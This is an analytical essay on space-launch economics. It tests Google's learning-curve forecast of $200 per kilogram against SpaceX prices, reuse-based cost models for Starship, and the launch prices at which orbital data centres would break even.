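Subtracting the 400 tonnes already launched barely changes the answer, which Google rounds to 370,000 tonnes. At 200 tonnes per flight, that is about 1,800 Starship flights, or 180 a year for the ten years to 2035.

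The target is nearly ten doublings away from the starting point. Every two doublings multiply the mass by 4 and the price by 0.64:

| Doublings since Falcon Heavy's introduction | Cumulative mass | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 tonnes | $1,800 |
| 2 | 1,600 tonnes | $1,150 |
| 4 | 6,400 tonnes | $740 |
| 6 | 25,600 tonnes | $470 |
| 8 | 102,400 tonnes | $300 |
| 10 | 409,600 tonnes | $190 |

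Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give a smaller case, in which SpaceX launches 104,000 tonnes and the price reaches about $300 by the mid-2030s. The formula reproduces it:

M∗ = 400 × (1,800 / 300)^3.106 = 400 × 261 ≈ 104,500 tonnes

Launching 72% less mass therefore raises the final price by only half. It would take about 520 flights, or 52 a year.

The Google team calls 180 flights a year ambitious but well below SpaceX's stated targets, and expects the actual number to start low and rise. But that flight count depends on a rocket that does not exist yet. Launching the same tonnage would take about 370 flights a year at V3's design payload of 100 tonnes, and about 860 at the estimated 43 tonnes that each of the first two orbital flights carried.

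### A few points on the learning rate

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues got learning rates of 18% to 24% from different starting points, and rates within that range imply very different tonnages. The table changes only the rate and keeps Google's starting point of $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes.

| Learning rate | Threshold mass for $200 | Threshold mass for $300 | Price after 368,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
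| 18% | 861,000 tonnes | 209,000 tonnes | $255 |
| 20% | 368,000 tonnes | 105,000 tonnes | $200 |
| 22% | 184,000 tonnes | 59,000 tonnes | $156 |
| 24% | 103,000 tonnes | 37,000 tonnes | $121 |

The tonnage needed to reach $200 per kilogram varies more than eightfold across Google's own range of learning rates. At an 18% learning rate, it would take about 430 flights a year for ten years, each carrying 200 tonnes, and at 24% it would take about 51 a year.

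The last column looks much steadier because it uses the curve to calculate price from tonnage. If SpaceX launched 368,000 tonnes, the price would be between $121 and $255 per kilogram, a factor of about two. That range is more useful than a required tonnage for judging whether launch could become cheap enough. But it still assumes the starting point, and so far the price has not fallen along the curve from there.

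### The curve against prices since 2018

SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes by the end of March 2026. The 485 tonnes of the next quarter bring the total to about 7,900, nearly 20 times the mass at Google's starting point. After 4.3 doublings, the curve gives:

1,800 × (7,900 / 400)^(−0.322) ≈ $690 per kilogram

That is 62% below the price at Falcon Heavy's introduction. The posted price has fallen much less. *The $200/kg Threshold*, published in September 2026, lists Falcon Heavy at $97 million, or $1,520 per kilogram at maximum payload, which is 17% below the 2018 price of about $1,830 in 2026 dollars. The real fall may be smaller, because SpaceX was already charging $97 million in 2022 and the figure may be out of date. If it is a 2022 price, it is about $1,690 in 2026 dollars, only 8% below the 2018 price.

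Falcon 9 allows a cleaner comparison because it flies far more often and SpaceX has updated its price more recently. In 2026 dollars, its price at full payload fell from about $3,500 per kilogram in 2018 to $3,200 in 2026. At Google's 20% learning rate, it would have fallen to about $1,340. The actual decline was about 2% per doubling, which is closer to the 6% that Terzi and Nicoli found within a single rocket family than to Google's rate.

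Agüera y Arcas and colleagues anchor the curve in 2018 anyway because, they argue, the price at a new rocket's introduction is a critical inflection point, "likely tied to some underlying economic reality", while later prices depend more on the market. The 77% margin that Su and colleagues estimated for Falcon 9's government launches gives this argument some support. On this view, the posted price stayed high because SpaceX kept the savings, and the underlying cost may have followed the curve down.

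The available cost estimates suggest that even if SpaceX had given up its entire margin, the price of a Falcon 9 launch would still be well above the curve's $690 per kilogram. Su and colleagues' cost figure for a flight comes to roughly $1,150 per kilogram in 2026 dollars. Musk's best-case marginal cost of $15 million, from 2020, is about $860 per kilogram even with the heaviest load the rocket has ever lifted while still landing its booster.

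An introductory price is not always close to cost either, since a company that needs the flights may bid below cost, as SpaceX did in one run of Su and colleagues' model. Falcon Heavy's price was also never an offer to launch 63.8 tonnes. Musk's 2018 price for a launch that can lift that much was about $3,100 per kilogram in 2026 dollars. Starting Google's curve at that price, and at the same 400 tonnes, raises the threshold from 368,000 tonnes to about 2 million. If the right comparison is Musk's cheaper configuration, in which only the centre booster is lost, the starting price is about $2,150 per kilogram and the threshold is about 640,000 tonnes. So the argument for using the introductory price leads to 370,000 tonnes only if one also accepts pairing that price with a payload it did not cover.

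A better defence is that launch prices fall in steps, so the price will stay above a smooth curve for years until the next rocket lowers it. The eight years of flat prices would then be one such period, and Starship would bring the next drop.

The one public Starship contract gives some idea of whether the drop will be large enough. Voyager expects its $90 million flight in 2029. If SpaceX keeps launching at its 2025 rate, it will have launched about 13,400 tonnes by the start of that year, which puts the curve's price at about $580 per kilogram. A $90 million flight matches that price if it can carry about 155 tonnes. At $90 million per flight, V3 would be well above the curve, at $900 per kilogram, while a 200-tonne V4 would be below it, at $450. One contract for an unusual payload can't settle the question, but it suggests that Starship could plausibly put SpaceX back on Google's curve.

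### Starting again from 2026

If prices had followed the curve since 2018, it would not matter where on it a forecaster started. Every point would lead to the same 368,000 tonnes. Because they have not, starting from the latest price gives a very different answer. With 7,900 tonnes launched and Falcon Heavy at $1,520 per kilogram:

M∗ = 7,900 × (1,520 / 200)^3.106 = 7,900 × 545 ≈ 4.3 million tonnes

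This is almost 12 times Google's figure. Extrapolating the restarted curve gives a price of about $440 per kilogram when SpaceX has launched 368,000 tonnes in total.

The threshold rises overall because the starting mass grew 20-fold, which raised the threshold by the same factor. The starting price fell by at most 17%, which on its own would cut the threshold by less than half.

The next table shows how much the choice of starting point matters, with the learning rate held at 20% and the target at $200 per kilogram. Prices are in 2026 dollars, except for Google's.

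| Starting point | Price per kilogram | Mass already launched | Threshold mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy in 2018, Google's figure | $1,800 | 400 tonnes | 368,000 tonnes |
| Falcon Heavy in 2018, centre booster discarded | $2,150 | 400 tonnes | 640,000 tonnes |
| Falcon Heavy in 2018, all boosters discarded | $3,100 | 400 tonnes | 2.0 million tonnes |
| Falcon Heavy in 2026, posted price | $1,520 | 7,900 tonnes | 4.3 million tonnes |
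| Falcon 9 in 2026, posted price | $3,200 | 7,900 tonnes | 43 million tonnes |
| Starship, Voyager's price at 100 tonnes | $900 | 7,900 tonnes | 845,000 tonnes |
| Starship, Voyager's price at 200 tonnes | $450 | 7,900 tonnes | 98,000 tonnes |

The Falcon 9 row best matches what SpaceX's customers buy, but its 43 million tonnes is useless for planning. It mostly confirms that the price will not fall to $200 per kilogram however often Falcon 9 flies.

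By Google's reasoning, the learning curve should restart with the next new rocket, Starship. But Voyager's contract is the only public guide to Starship's price, and doubling the assumed payload from 100 to 200 tonnes cuts the mass needed to reach $200 per kilogram by a factor of more than eight.

The mass Starship must launch to reach $200 per kilogram depends on how much of SpaceX's earlier experience counts. Starship's two orbital flights have delivered an estimated 87 tonnes. Starting from that mass and $900 per kilogram, the threshold is only about 9,300 tonnes, or 93 full flights. Starting from everything SpaceX has launched, it is 845,000 tonnes. The right starting mass is somewhere between 87 tonnes and SpaceX's total, because most of what the company learned from Falcon 9 about landing boosters and running a busy launch site should carry over to Starship, but little of what it learned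 about building a disposable upper stage will.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, stressing that the required mass is "highly sensitive to chosen initial conditions" and stating the conditions they chose. The warning is fair, but they do not show how large the effect is. Their only alternative case changes the tonnage but keeps the same starting point and learning rate, so a reader could easily conclude that the plausible range is $200 to $300 per kilogram. Their June 2026 revision still starts at 400 tonnes, although SpaceX had by then launched nearly 20 times that mass.

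### Plausibility and prediction

Google's broadest reply comes from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who write that they are "not trying to predict the actual future price of launch" and want only to assess what the underlying economics could support. This answers some of the criticism. A plausibility argument can hold even though SpaceX charged more than it had to between 2018 and 2026, and it needs only one reasonable set of assumptions that leads to $200 per kilogram. Several sets do, including a 24% learning rate or a Starship that carries 200 tonnes at Voyager's price. Either one lowers the threshold to about 100,000 tonnes, or 500 flights carrying 200 tonnes each.

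The reply is less convincing as a defence of the number itself. The paper's abstract gives a price of at most $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, and the methods section describes customer prices at that level as plausible. Beals wrote in the announcement that prices "may fall to less than $200/kg" if the learning rate holds. Readers can reasonably treat this as a forecast, despite the team's careful wording, and a forecast needs an error range. Lafond and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of a factor of about 2.5 for a ten-year forecast based on only five yearly changes in price. SpaceX's curve is based on about as little information, so a central forecast of $200 would have a range of $80 to $500, even if the tonnage were certain.

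Google's curve can also make a low price look plausible because it depends only on the tonnage launched, not on the rocket. It gives the same price for a given tonnage whether or not the upper stage comes back. Suppose Starship never enters regular service and SpaceX keeps launching 2,200 tonnes a year on Falcon rockets until the end of 2035. SpaceX would then have launched about 29,000 tonnes in total, and the curve would put the price at about $450 per kilogram, roughly half of what a Falcon 9 flight costs SpaceX per kilogram by the most favourable estimate. The Google team acknowledges that the $200 target is unlikely without Starship-like rockets, though the reason it gives is Falcon's limited payload space.

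For this reason, the 370,000 tonnes is most useful as a check on scale. At a continued 20% learning rate, reaching $200 per kilogram would not take an unreasonable number of flights, at least from Google's starting point. But SpaceX may not need to launch that much to reach $200, because the price also depends on the rocket's design. A fully reusable rocket could reach that price after a few hundred flights, while a partly reusable one could carry millions of tonnes without reaching it.

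## Cost models built from rocket reuse instead of tonnage

A forecaster can also estimate what a rocket will cost by adding up the expenses of one flight. For a rocket whose two stages both return, the sum is:

cost per kilogram = (B / n + U / k + R + F + G) / m

B is the cost of building a booster, and n is the number of flights it makes. U and k are the building cost and number of flights for the upper stage. R is the cost of refurbishing both stages after a flight, F is the cost of propellant, G is the cost of ground crews and the launch site, and m is the payload in kilograms. The formula does not include the tonnage launched to date. The result is the launch company's cost, before any margin.

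### Forethought's estimate for Starship

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study of the economics of orbital computing by the research organisation Forethought, gives a worked example for Starship. In the example, a booster costs $60 million to build and an upper stage costs $30 million. Refurbishment, propellant and ground operations together cost $5 million per flight at first.

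| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Build cost per flight | Other costs per flight | Total per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $90 million | $5 million | $95 million | 200 tonnes | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $36 million | $5 million | $41 million | 180 tonnes | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $9 million | $5 million | $14 million | 150 tonnes | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $3.6 million | $4 million | $7.6 million | 150 tonnes | $51 |
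| 50 | 50 | $1.8 million | $3 million | $4.8 million | 150 tonnes | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $0.9 million | $2 million | $2.9 million | 150 tonnes | $19 |

The payload shrinks as more of the rocket returns, because a returning stage has to carry landing propellant and recovery equipment. Even so, the first ten flights account for more than four-fifths of the total saving. Most of the remaining saving also comes from spreading the build cost over more flights, but about a quarter of it comes from assuming that other costs fall from $5 million to $2 million per flight as reuse becomes routine. If those costs stayed at $5 million, the cost at 100 flights would be $39 per kilogram, twice the figure in the table.

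Forethought estimates that propellant (about $900,000) and ground operations ($1.1 million) together cannot fall much below $2 million per flight. That gives a floor of about $13 per kilogram for a 150-tonne payload, or $10 for 200 tonnes. Musk's 2019 target for a whole flight was also $2 million, so meeting it would leave almost nothing for building and refurbishing the rocket.

The cost can fall below about $200 per kilogram only if the upper stage is reused. If SpaceX reused the booster indefinitely but built a new upper stage for each flight, the cost would still be $194. SpaceX similarly warns in its prospectus that large numbers of AI satellites "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". But with 25 flights per booster and only three per upper stage, the cost would fall to about $116.

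Forethought supports its 10-flight and 25-flight cases by pointing to Falcon 9 boosters, which typically fly about 15 times. That is fair evidence for Starship's booster but weaker evidence for its upper stage, which SpaceX has yet to refly and which heats up to more than 1,400°C as it returns from orbit.

### Google's estimate

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a similar calculation to check their learning curve. They took the size, engines and payload of Starship V4 from SpaceX's published plans, and refurbishment costs and failure rates from Falcon 9.

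| | Forethought | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Payload with both stages reused | 150 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| No reuse | $475 per kilogram | about $460 per kilogram |
| 10 flights per stage | $93 | under about $60 |
| 100 flights per stage | $19 | under about $15 |
| Propellant per flight | $0.9 million | about $1.6 million |

The two estimates assume almost the same cost to build the rocket. Google's $460 per kilogram comes to $92 million for a 200-tonne flight, or about $90 million for the vehicle after subtracting propellant. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* also puts the build cost at about $90 million.

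Payload explains most of the difference at 10 flights. With 200 tonnes on board, Forethought's $14 million flight would cost $70 per kilogram instead of $93. The remaining $10 or so comes from Forethought's larger allowance for running each flight, which outweighs its cheaper propellant. At 100 flights, payload explains the entire difference.

The more important disagreement is about refurbishment. Google's main estimate sets it at about 1% of the vehicle's cost per flight, in line with Falcon 9. When the team raised this to 15%, the cost at 100 flights rose to $38 per kilogram. But 15% of a $90 million rocket is $13.5 million, or about $67 per kilogram before any other expense. Both Google results are consistent with applying the percentage to only about $34 million of hardware, roughly the price of the upper stage, though the paper does not show the calculation. If refurbishment cost 15%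 of the whole rocket, the total would be about $80 per kilogram at 100 flights and $120 at 10.

If refurbishing a rocket for each flight costs a fraction f of the price of a new one, total refurbishment spending equals that price after 1/f flights, and flying the rocket longer saves little more per flight. When refurbishment costs 1% of the price, reuse keeps lowering the cost per flight for about 100 flights, but at 15% most of the savings come in the first seven.

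Google added a 75% margin to its 10-flight cost to get a price of just under $250 per kilogram. The same margin on Forethought's figures gives a price of about $370 at 10 flights and about $200 at 25. So if SpaceX keeps its Falcon margins, each Starship may have to fly about 25 times before customers pay $200 per kilogram.

### How many flights a target requires

The formula can be turned round to give the number of flights needed, much as Wright's law gives a threshold mass. Suppose both stages fly N times, cost C to build together, and need r dollars of other spending per flight. To reach a target cost of c per kilogram:

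N = C / (m × c − r)

Using Forethought's $90 million build cost and $5 million for other costs, and rounding up:

| Target cost per kilogram | Flights needed at 150 tonnes | Flights needed at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4 | 6 |
| $100 | 9 | 18 |
| $75 | 15 | 36 |
| $50 | 36 | Never |

In the last cell, the other costs alone come to $50 per kilogram, so no amount of reuse is enough. The current version, V3, is designed to carry 100 tonnes, and Forethought's 150 tonnes falls between V3 and the planned V4. On V3, the 10-flight case costs $140 per kilogram instead of $93. With the estimated 43 tonnes that each of the first two orbital flights carried, the same case would cost about $330 per kilogram.

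Part-filled flights raise the cost further. Koelle and Janovsky (2007), in *Development and Transportation Costs of Space Launch Systems*, put the average load at about 80% of capacity, which would raise Forethought's 10-flight cost from $93 to $117 per kilogram. SpaceX has done slightly better on its Starlink flights, whose loads averaged 85% of the heaviest Falcon 9 has carried while landing its booster. Its flights for customers averaged 45%, which would raise the 10-flight cost to about $210 per kilogram. An operator of orbital data centres would probably fill rockets nearly as well as SpaceX does for Starlink, because it would launch the same satellite many times.

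Lost vehicles reduce the number of flights over which SpaceX can spread the build cost. If each flight has a probability p of destroying a vehicle, and the company plans to retire it after N flights, the average number it will make is:

average flights = (1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

A stage cannot average more than 1/p flights, however long its planned life. A stage that SpaceX loses once in 20 flights will average no more than 20 flights, even if engineers designed it for 100. The table applies the same loss rate to both stages and keeps Forethought's other assumptions, including the 150-tonne payload.

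| Planned flights | No losses | 1 loss in 100 flights | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $93 | $96 | $108 | $125 |
| 25 | $51 | $54 | $68 | $91 |
| 100 | $19 | $23 | $44 | $73 |

Rocket losses hardly change the cost estimate for a rocket that flies 10 times, but they make the lowest cost forecasts much harder to reach. NASA lost two orbiters in 135 Shuttle flights, or about one in 68. A loss during ascent also destroys the cargo, which for a data-centre operator could be worth far more than the launch.

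### Recovering the development cost

Neither estimate includes the cost of developing Starship, which SpaceX put at more than $15 billion in its prospectus. Falcon 9 cost about $400 million to develop, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Development cost per kilogram depends directly on tonnage, falling as SpaceX launches more mass. The table spreads $15 billion evenly over ten years of launches, first without interest and then with a 10% annual return.

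| Tonnage over ten years | Added cost per kilogram, no interest | Added cost per kilogram, 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 370,000 tonnes (Google's main case) | $41 | $66 |
| 104,000 tonnes (Google's smaller case) | $144 | $235 |
| 22,000 tonnes (SpaceX's 2025 rate) | $680 | $1,110 |

Development cost is smaller than the cost of flying at Google's tonnage, but it would be several times larger than all other costs combined at the 2025 rate.

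SpaceX does not have to recover its development cost from launch customers. It has already spent the money, so a profit-seeking company would now set its price by what customers will pay, and Starlink's profits could cover whatever launch revenue does not. Development cost matters more for competitors, because a company deciding whether to build its own fully reusable rocket has to expect enough traffic to repay the investment. If few companies can expect that, SpaceX will face less pressure to pass on its savings.

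Annual fixed costs also add less per kilogram when there are more flights. If keeping Starship ready to fly adds $1 billion a year to Forethought's figures, the 10-flight case rises from $93 to $160 per kilogram at 100 flights a year, but only to $100 at 1,000 flights a year.

### Production learning against reuse

Engineers were building such models decades before Starship. One of the best known is Koelle's TRANSCOST, first issued in 1980, which estimates a launch system's development, production and operating costs from data on past projects. The fifth edition (1991) extended the method to reusable winged vehicles using experience with aircraft, because there was little data from spaceflight. Wertz (2000), in *Economic Model of Reusable vs. Expendable Launch Vehicles*, complained that the industry usually assumed without proof that reuse would save money, even though the Shuttle suggested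 it might not.

Unlike Forethought's table, these models account for the fact that a company that reuses its rockets builds few of them, and so loses most of the savings that come from practice in manufacturing. For example, *A Critical Parameter Optimization of Launch Vehicle Costs* (Herrmann, 2006) assumes that the second rocket costs 80% as much as the first, and measures refurbishment cost as a fraction of the original purchase cost.

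Koelle and Janovsky compared two hypothetical rockets that each deliver 54 tonnes a year to geosynchronous transfer orbit for 30 years. They assumed that production costs fall by 12.5% with each doubling of cumulative production for both rockets, and excluded development costs.

| | Expendable rocket | Reusable rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Payload per flight | 9 tonnes | 4.5 tonnes |
| Flights per year | 6 | 12 |
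| Rockets built | 180 | 5 |
| Cost of the first rocket | €220 million | €600 million |
| Cost of the last rocket | about €65 million | about €360 million |
| Production cost per flight | €81 million | €7 million |
| Fixed launch-site cost per flight | €50 million | €25 million |
| Other costs per flight | €22 million | €12 million |
| Total per kilogram | €17,000 | €9,700 |

Learning lowers the cost of the expendable rocket far more, by 70% over the production run. The reusable rocket is still cheaper, but by less than half, which is why Koelle and Janovsky did not expect reusable rockets to be cheaper by orders of magnitude in this market. The fixed launch-site cost makes up 58% of the reusable rocket's total, so its cost per flight depends more on a high flight rate. At one flight a year, a reusable flight costs about nine times as much as in the table, and an expendable flight about three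 times as much.

Koelle and Janovsky's results are more favourable to a rocket as big as Starship. They concluded from earlier design studies that expendable rockets are cheaper for payloads below about 10 tonnes to LEO. They estimated that reuse might halve the cost for a 20-tonne payload and cut it more than tenfold for 100 tonnes, if the rocket flies often. But those were paper designs, and nobody had flown a fully reusable rocket of any size.

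Payload loss can also cancel the saving from reuse. Timm (2023) modeled launch costs for a rocket based on Rocket Lab's Neutron. *The Economics of Rocket Reusability* is a presentation from the cost group of the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The model's illustrative inputs include $80 million for the first booster built, a 15% learning rate and $5 million for each refurbishment. Building a new booster for each of 100 flights would cost an average of about $35 million per flight. Flying five boosters 20 times each would cost about $8 million per flight, including refurbishment. Including the second stage and launch operations, a flight costs about $59 million with a new booster and $32 million with a reused one.

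Neutron carries about 15 tonnes when Rocket Lab discards the booster and only 8 tonnes when it lands, so both versions cost about $4,000 per kilogram on these inputs, with the expendable one slightly cheaper. Timm concluded that fully expendable rockets may cost less per kilogram when customers use the whole payload capacity. In one case Timm tested, with a fifth of the flights expendable, the refurbishment cost had to fall from $5 million to $1.8 million to match the cost per kilogram of fully expendable rockets.

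Starship should do better than Neutron because it loses less payload to reuse, about 25% against 47% in Forethought's table. Falcon 9 loses about 24% when it lands its booster. Starship's figure is still a design estimate, though, and its upper stage needs a heat shield, which adds weight that Falcon 9 doesn't carry.

### What becomes of the threshold mass

In a reuse model, the threshold is a number of flights per vehicle, which SpaceX could reach after launching very little mass. By Forethought's figures, five Starships that each flew four times would bring the cost below $200 per kilogram after 3,000 tonnes. If SpaceX kept a 75% margin, five Starships flying 25 times each would bring the customer's price to about $200 per kilogram after roughly 19,000 tonnes, or 5% of Google's 370,000 tonnes. In practice SpaceX would need to launch more, because it also has to pay for test vehicles that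 fly only once.

SpaceX could also launch the full 370,000 tonnes without reaching the target. If refurbishment cost 15% of the price of the whole rocket, on top of Forethought's $5 million per flight, a 100-tonne flight would cost $185 per kilogram before counting the vehicle. No plausible margin would then allow a price of $200 per kilogram, however many tonnes SpaceX had launched.

Tonnage is a much better guide to cost if SpaceX never reuses the upper stage economically, because every flight would then need a new one. Launching 370,000 tonnes would take about 2,060 upper stages at 180 tonnes each. If the fiftieth costs $30 million and costs fall 15% with each doubling of the total built, the last would cost about $12.5 million. With boosters that fly 25 times, the launch cost would fall from about $208 to $111 per kilogram. At a 75% margin, the price would still be about $440 per kilogram.

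### Where experience still counts

Engineers still need experience with reusable rockets to learn how to make them last. Forethought already assumes this learning in its falling operating costs. In its prospectus, SpaceX lists durable heat shields and rapid engine refurbishment among the challenges it has yet to solve. Engineers can test materials on the ground, but they can learn how a whole heat shield ages only by flying it repeatedly and inspecting it between flights.

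The Shuttle shows that experience may not be enough to make launches cheap. NASA's five orbiters averaged 27 flights each, slightly more than in Forethought's 25-flight case, but they stayed expensive to fly because they needed so much work between flights that reusing them many times saved little. SpaceX designed Starship to avoid much of that work, but nobody outside the company can check the refurbishment cost until SpaceX reflies upper stages regularly.

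Experience also reduces losses. SpaceX spreads the cost of its rockets over the flights it expects them to make, an estimate that accounts for how often recovery and refurbishment succeed. If losses in recovering Starship fell by about a third with each doubling of flights, as Su and colleagues found for launch failures, cutting them from one flight in 10 to one in 100 would take about 50 times as many flights. Starting from 20 flights, that means about 1,000 flights, or 100,000 tonnes at V3's design payload. Reducing losses would matter most for the lowest cost forecasts. With planned lives of 25 flights, Forethought's figures give a cost below $100 per kilogram even if SpaceX loses one vehicle in 10.

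Tonnage is a poor measure of this experience. Falcon 9's upper stages are not reused, so SpaceX launched most of its 7,900 tonnes by mid-2026 without practicing upper-stage reuse, the hardest part of Starship. Engineers would also learn about as much about re-entry from a V4 carrying 200 tonnes as from a V3 carrying 100 tonnes, but a learning curve based on tonnage would count the V4 flight as twice the experience.

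## The launch price at which orbital data centres break even

Whether a launch price of $200 or even $50 per kilogram is low enough depends on how heavy the satellites are, what they cost to build, how long they last and what a site on Earth would have cost instead. Most published break-even prices fall between about $50 and $1,000 per kilogram, and much of the spread comes from differences in what analysts count. Engineers describe a satellite's weight by its mass per kilowatt of power, and one kilogram per kilowatt equals one tonne per megawatt.

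### Launch against the electricity bill

Google made the narrowest comparison, between the cost of launching a kilowatt of solar power and the cost of buying a kilowatt on Earth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the Starlink V2 mini satellite, which weighs 575 kg, as their example. SpaceX doesn't publish its power, so they estimated it from about 105 square metres of solar panel, sunlight of 1.361 kilowatts per square metre, cells that convert 22% of it, and a 90% covering of cells:

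105 × 1.361 × 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 28.3 kW

Launching the satellite at $200 per kilogram costs $115,000. Spread over 28.3 kilowatts and a five-year life, that is about $810 per kilowatt per year.

For data centres on Earth, the team took electricity prices of 6 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and added 9% to 40% for cooling and other overheads. This gives a yearly power cost of between $570 and $3,000 per kilowatt. Launch at $200 per kilogram works out at $810 per kilowatt per year, near the bottom of that range, which is why Google treats $200 as the price at which launch stops being prohibitive. By the same calculation, the break-even launch price is about $140 per kilogram against a data centre with the cheapest power and about $740 against one with the most expensive.

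Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stress that their comparison is incomplete. It leaves out the cost of making the satellites, the chips that both kinds of data centre need, and the buildings needed only on the ground. A Starlink satellite also carries no AI servers or the large radiators that would cool them, so a computing satellite could well be heavier for the same power. At $200 per kilogram, launching the three other satellites in the comparison, all built for communications, would cost between $1,470 and $7,500 per kilowatt per year.

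The operator pays for the launch up front but for electricity over time, so if it needs a 10% annual return, the $810 rises to about $1,070.

### Forethought's two break-even prices

Forethought gives one break-even price for power alone, about $250 per kilogram, and a much lower one for the whole data centre, about $100.

The $250 figure covers a solar array like the one on SpaceX's newest Starlink satellites. Forethought assumes that the panels lose 8% of their output each year, so an array that must still supply one kilowatt after five years has to start with about 1.6. Such an array weighs 17.56 kg and costs $1,198 to make. The alternative on Earth is an off-grid plant with solar panels, twelve hours of batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather, which costs $5,590 for each kilowatt of continuous power. The launch price at which the two cost the same is:

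(5,590 − 1,198) / 17.56 ≈ $250 per kilogram

A lighter array, at 8.43 kg and $752, would break even at a launch price of about $570. If the operator on Earth cannot get a gas turbine and relies on batteries, the ground plant costs $20,307 per kilowatt and the break-even launch price for the Starlink-type array rises to nearly $1,100.

The weak point in Forethought's estimate is that it charges the whole cost of the ground plant to five years of electricity, although solar panels and turbines last far longer. Spreading the cost over 20 years, with a 10% return on both sides of the comparison, lowers the break-even price from $250 to about $75 per kilogram. Batteries wear out sooner, so the true figure is somewhat higher. Using the usual lifetime cost of power stations, Forethought itself finds that space solar power becomes cheaper than any source on Earth at a similar launch price, around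 $50 per kilogram.

Forethought's estimate for the whole data centre covers five years of running one gigawatt of computing, with the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware in every case. It spreads the cost of the ground buildings over 20 years.

| Scenario | Five-year cost per gigawatt | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
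| Earth, off-grid with solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100, hardware 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50, hardware 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, orbit is $1.8 billion, or 5%, cheaper than the best option on Earth, a thin margin for hardware nobody has built. Forethought expects radiators at least 13 times better per kilogram than those on the International Space Station. Without any improvement on the station's 1990s design, the cost in orbit would rise by about $3.5 billion even at $100 per kilogram, erasing the saving. The orbital scenarios also change the hardware's mass along with the launch price, so cheaper launch alone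 does not explain the fall in cost from $48.2 billion to $30.3 billion.

### The allowance for failed chips

AI chips fail often. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, and takes 9% a year as the rate at which chips fail for good. On Earth a technician swaps the dead chip. In orbit the chip stays dead, and its share of the solar panels, radiators and launch cost goes to waste. After five years the fraction of chips lost is:

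1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38%

Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. It adds nothing for replacement chips, because an operator on Earth would have to buy those too.

In the $100 scenario, the allowance for chip failures accounts for about $2.6 billion of the $35.0 billion. It may be too high, because a fleet that loses 9% of its chips each year still has about 80% of them working on average over the five years, so 25% more hardware would deliver the same total computing. But the 9% rate comes from a data centre on the ground, and nobody knows the rate in orbit. If the rate in orbit were twice as high, the allowance would be 63% and the cost in orbit about $36.7 billion, the same as the best option on Earth.

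### Turyshev's condition

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, put these costs into one inequality. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wanted a test that any orbital data centre serving users on Earth would have to pass:

(L + B) × m + C_link + C_ops ≤ C_Earth

L is the launch price per kilogram, and B is the cost of building and testing a kilogram of satellite. The mass m is the number of kilograms of satellite per kilowatt that reaches the computers. C_link is the cost per kilowatt of sending data to and from the ground, and C_ops covers operations and other costs over the satellite's life. C_Earth is the cost of building a kilowatt of data centre on Earth, excluding chips.

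Turyshev estimated m from the physics. A satellite that delivers one megawatt to its computers needs 16.9 kg of solar panels and 12.5 kg of radiators per kilowatt. The frame, propulsion, shielding and other parts add between 5 and 30 kg, which makes 34 to 59 kg in all. Turyshev took 40 kg per kilowatt and a ground cost of $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. With nothing allowed for links or operations, the condition becomes:

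L + B ≤ $250 to $1,000 per kilogram

That sum has to pay for both the launch and the satellite. *The $200/kg Threshold* allows $8 million per megawatt for building everything except the computers. Its design weighs 41.4 tonnes per megawatt, so this comes to about $193 per kilogram and leaves between $57 and $807 per kilogram for launch. The lower end is closer to what most builders pay on the ground, since the same analysis cites an average of $11.3 million per megawatt for the building and its power and cooling equipment, before land and computers. Each $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links or operations reduces the launch allowance by $25 per kilogram.

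Satellites also fail before the end of their planned lives. If a satellite has a yearly failure rate λ and a planned life of T years, Turyshev multiplies the cost of each unit of computing it delivers by:

λT / (1 − e^(−λT))

For a five-year life, the penalty is 1.27 at a failure rate of 10% a year and 1.58 at 20%. Turyshev also considers that chips in orbit fall behind newer ones. If the best chips on Earth improve by 20% a year relative to the satellite's, the penalty at a 10% failure rate rises to 1.93. With no link or operating costs, that would cut an allowance of $250 per kilogram to about $130. This somewhat overstates the disadvantage of orbit, because chips on Earth also age, though an operator there can replace them and keep the building.

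Orbital data centres also face a limit on data transfer that a lower launch price cannot remove. A satellite can exchange data with the ground only while it passes over a station and the sky is clear. With one laser link of 200 gigabits per second and four ground stations, Turyshev calculates a limit of about 15 gigabytes for every kilowatt-hour of computing on a one-megawatt satellite, and a tenth of that on a ten-megawatt one. Simulations that run for days on data sent up in advance stay within the limit, but services that constantly read from storage on Earth may not. Turyshev expects the early uses to be processing images in orbit and computing inside communications networks. A satellite that sorts its own photographs saves the cost of sending them all down, so its owner can afford a much higher launch price than the owner of a satellite that competes with data centres on Earth.

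### Replacing the hardware

In Turyshev's follow-up study of maintenance, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), planned replacement of computers alone would need 2.9 to 4.0 tonnes of cargo per megawatt each year, plus 0.5 to 1.0 tonnes of packaging. The study's goal for a mature industry is 3 to 5 tonnes in total. At $100 per kilogram, that would cost $300 to $500 per kilowatt per year, on top of the original launch. By comparison, replacing Google's whole satellite every five years would take only about 4 tonnes per megawatt per year.

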